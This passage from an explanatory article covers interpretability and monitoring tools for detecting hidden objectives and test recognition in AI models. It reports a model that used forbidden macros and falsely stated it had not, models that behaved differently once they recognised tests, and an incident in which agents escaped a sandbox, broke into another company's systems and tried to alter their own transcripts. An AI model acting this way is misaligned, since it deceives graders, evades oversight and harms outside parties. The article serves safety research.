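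In a case involving Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, the descriptions made the behaviour look worse. The instructions for a programming task forbade macros, which automate steps. The model used one anyway and added a line to its program stating that it hadn't. Its written reasoning did not explain why, but the descriptions referred to misleading whoever graded the task.

In these cases the researchers already had a strange answer to explain, and the tool helped them choose between explanations. That is valuable, but easier than finding a trait that has not yet caused any odd behaviour. Without planted secrets in models of this size, nobody can say how many such traits the audits missed.

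### Single words from the middle of a computation

The Jacobian lens is a simpler tool that lists the words a model is ready to use. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced it at Anthropic. A Jacobian is a table of slopes. For each layer, the researchers measured how a small change in the residual stream there would affect the residual stream at the last layer, for the same token and later ones, and averaged the slopes over 1,000 prompts. The model already has a table, W, that turns its last layer into a score for every token. Apart from a rescaling step, the lens is:

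scores = W · J · h

where J is the table of average slopes. Suppose h has only two numbers, 3 and 1. If W and J together give the word "fake" slopes of 2 and −1, its score is 2 × 3 − 1 × 1, or 5. If they give "rabbit" slopes of 0 and 1, its score is 1. "Fake" is therefore higher on the list.

The averaging picks out what the model could say in many situations, not just its next word. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it produced an ordinary count, but the lens also showed "halfway" and "done". In a model with the reward-model objective, the lens showed "reward" and "bias", and in one trained to write malicious code, it showed "secretly" and "trick".

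Gurnee and colleagues also trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted it, and words such as "honest" appeared in the lens. Ablating what the training had added removed most of the improvement. This suggests the lens can find things that affect behaviour, not just words that accompany it.

The lens finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its results for roughly the first third of the layers are mostly meaningless. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* points out that it shows which concepts are present but not how the model computes them. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* could not reproduce its advantage over the logit lens, an older method that applies W directly to a middle layer. The logit lens did better at all 11 layers tested in a small GPT-2 model and at 22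 of 23 in a medium one. The new lens may need a larger model than these, which are tiny by current standards, or the result may have depended on how the testers scored the comparison.

Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that sorts the activations into groups, calculates a separate table of slopes for each, and then mostly discards the groups that give poor results. In their tests, this version found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably.

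The lens is better suited to everyday monitoring than a natural language autoencoder because it takes less computing power. *Anthropic's J-Lens a research engineer's analysis* found that the lens takes almost none when it is used to watch for a small set of words while a model writes. A natural language autoencoder writes about 500 tokens for every token it examines, so a full description of a 10,000-token conversation would be about five million tokens long, and auditors have to choose which parts to read.

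### Does the model recognise a test?

Claude Sonnet 4.5 never misbehaved in Anthropic's alignment tests until researchers used steering to suppress its recognition that it was being tested. The company's system card also reports evidence of this recognition from sparse autoencoders. Researchers gave the same test scenarios to versions of the model from early and late in the final stages of training, and some of the features that had strengthened most were about fake or suspicious content.

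The Jacobian lens gave a similar result. During tests of Sonnet 4.5's alignment, words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens, and ablating the corresponding directions sometimes revealed harmful behaviour that the model had not otherwise shown. As with steering, the ablation may have caused some of this behaviour. But three methods that work in different ways all found signs of recognition, so one faulty tool is unlikely to have produced them.

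Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured how often signs of test recognition appeared in Claude Opus 4.6. An AI judge looked for these signs in the descriptions for 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses. They counted the whole conversation if any of the 50 descriptions contained a sign.

| Source of the conversations | Share with signs of test recognition |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming ability | 26% |
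| Test of whether the model does damage while coding | 16% |
| Anthropic staff using Claude for programming | 4% |
| Ordinary use of the Claude website | Less than 1% |

In the test of damaging behaviour, the model never wrote that it suspected a test.

Counting a conversation because of one description in 50 makes false alarms more likely. A judge that was wrong about only one description in 1,000 would still wrongly count about 5% of conversations. The researchers treated rates up to about 5% as noise, and 10 of their 16 tests were above that level. The 4% among Anthropic's staff was two conversations out of 50, both about designing tests.

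The researchers couldn't check the descriptions against the model's true beliefs, so they varied how obvious the tests were. When they rewrote the questions for eleven tests to sound like requests from real users, signs of recognition became less common or stayed the same in every test. Steering the model towards or away from recognising tests also moved the measurement in the expected direction. The measurement therefore tracks recognition, but it doesn't give the true rate. On a blackmail test, the descriptions showed recognition less often than the model's written reasoning did, partly because the 50 randomly chosen tokens usually missed the relevant passage.

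Developers can use these measurements to find tests that are too obvious. A test that the model rarely recognises as a test is better evidence of how it behaves in real use.

### Models that write down less of their reasoning

Developers have so far relied mainly on reading what models write while they work. Lindsey cites evidence from both Anthropic and OpenAI that this is becoming less dependable. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, similarly found that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

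An incident in July 2026 shows how much investigators still depend on written reasoning. OpenAI's agents escaped from the restricted environment of a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two AI safety groups, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. According to *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), they worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' message board. The agents had looked for ways to alter their own transcripts, and had succeeded on a small scale in about 7% of those METR checked.

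Henry found no mention of activations or interpretability in METR's 91-page report or in OpenAI's own report. METR couldn't run the main model involved, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. In Henry's words, the model "looked unreadable because it went unread". But even with access, investigators would have had to examine hundreds of agents working together for days, and Henry acknowledges that the tools for this are immature. OpenAI's usual monitoring of written reasoning wasn't running, but the company said it would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, so written reasoning was still useful in this case.

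Anthropic can't yet rely mainly on monitoring its models' activations, which makes it difficult to argue that they are safe. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argues that its models are very unlikely to have a severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. It bases this partly on tests and audits, but acknowledges as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

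METR reviewed this part of the report in October 2026, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low as of July, but it based this mainly on the limits of what the models could do rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

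The argument that a model is safe because it isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe gets weaker as models become more capable. To stay equally confident, developers would have to replace it with evidence about their models' goals before the models reach that point.

### AI agents as investigators

The most hopeful reply is that better models can also do more of the inspecting. Human teams looked for the hidden objective in 2025, but a year later an AI agent did this alone, and a developer could run hundreds of copies of it. Agents also described every neuron in Goodfire's study of a Qwen model, which would have taken people far too long. Natural language autoencoders suit this work because they output ordinary text, which an agent can search and summarise across many conversations.

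Steinhardt (2026), in *Foundation Models for Oversight*, sets out a more ambitious plan for Transluce, the lab that traced the mistake about 9.11. He wants to train a model on a large collection of experiments on another model, and then on tasks whose answers researchers can verify. Finally, the first model would learn to answer questions such as whether the other has an objective it wouldn't disclose. Steinhardt says people must have good reason to trust the answers. The verified tasks could provide some, but researchers can't verify in advance whether a model has a hidden objective that nobody planted.

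Tests with planted secrets may also become less useful over time. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 as their investigator because it had no knowledge of the 2025 study. Newer models may have been trained on text about that study and could recognise the secret without investigating, so researchers will have to keep inventing new secrets and keep them unpublished.

A developer that suspects its newest model of hiding something can't simply trust another copy of that model to investigate it. The verbaliser is such a copy, although Fraser-Taliente and colleagues hope it will be honest even if the original isn't, because its training rewards complete descriptions of the activations. An older model might be easier to trust, and tsogt argues in *A Mechanistic Explanation for Why You Should Do Automated Interpretabiltiy* that weaker models can interpret larger ones. The hidden-objective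 experiment didn't test this, because the investigator, Sonnet 4.6, is much stronger than the version of Haiku 3.5 it investigated. Even so, Sonnet 4.6 failed at least 85% of the time without the training data.
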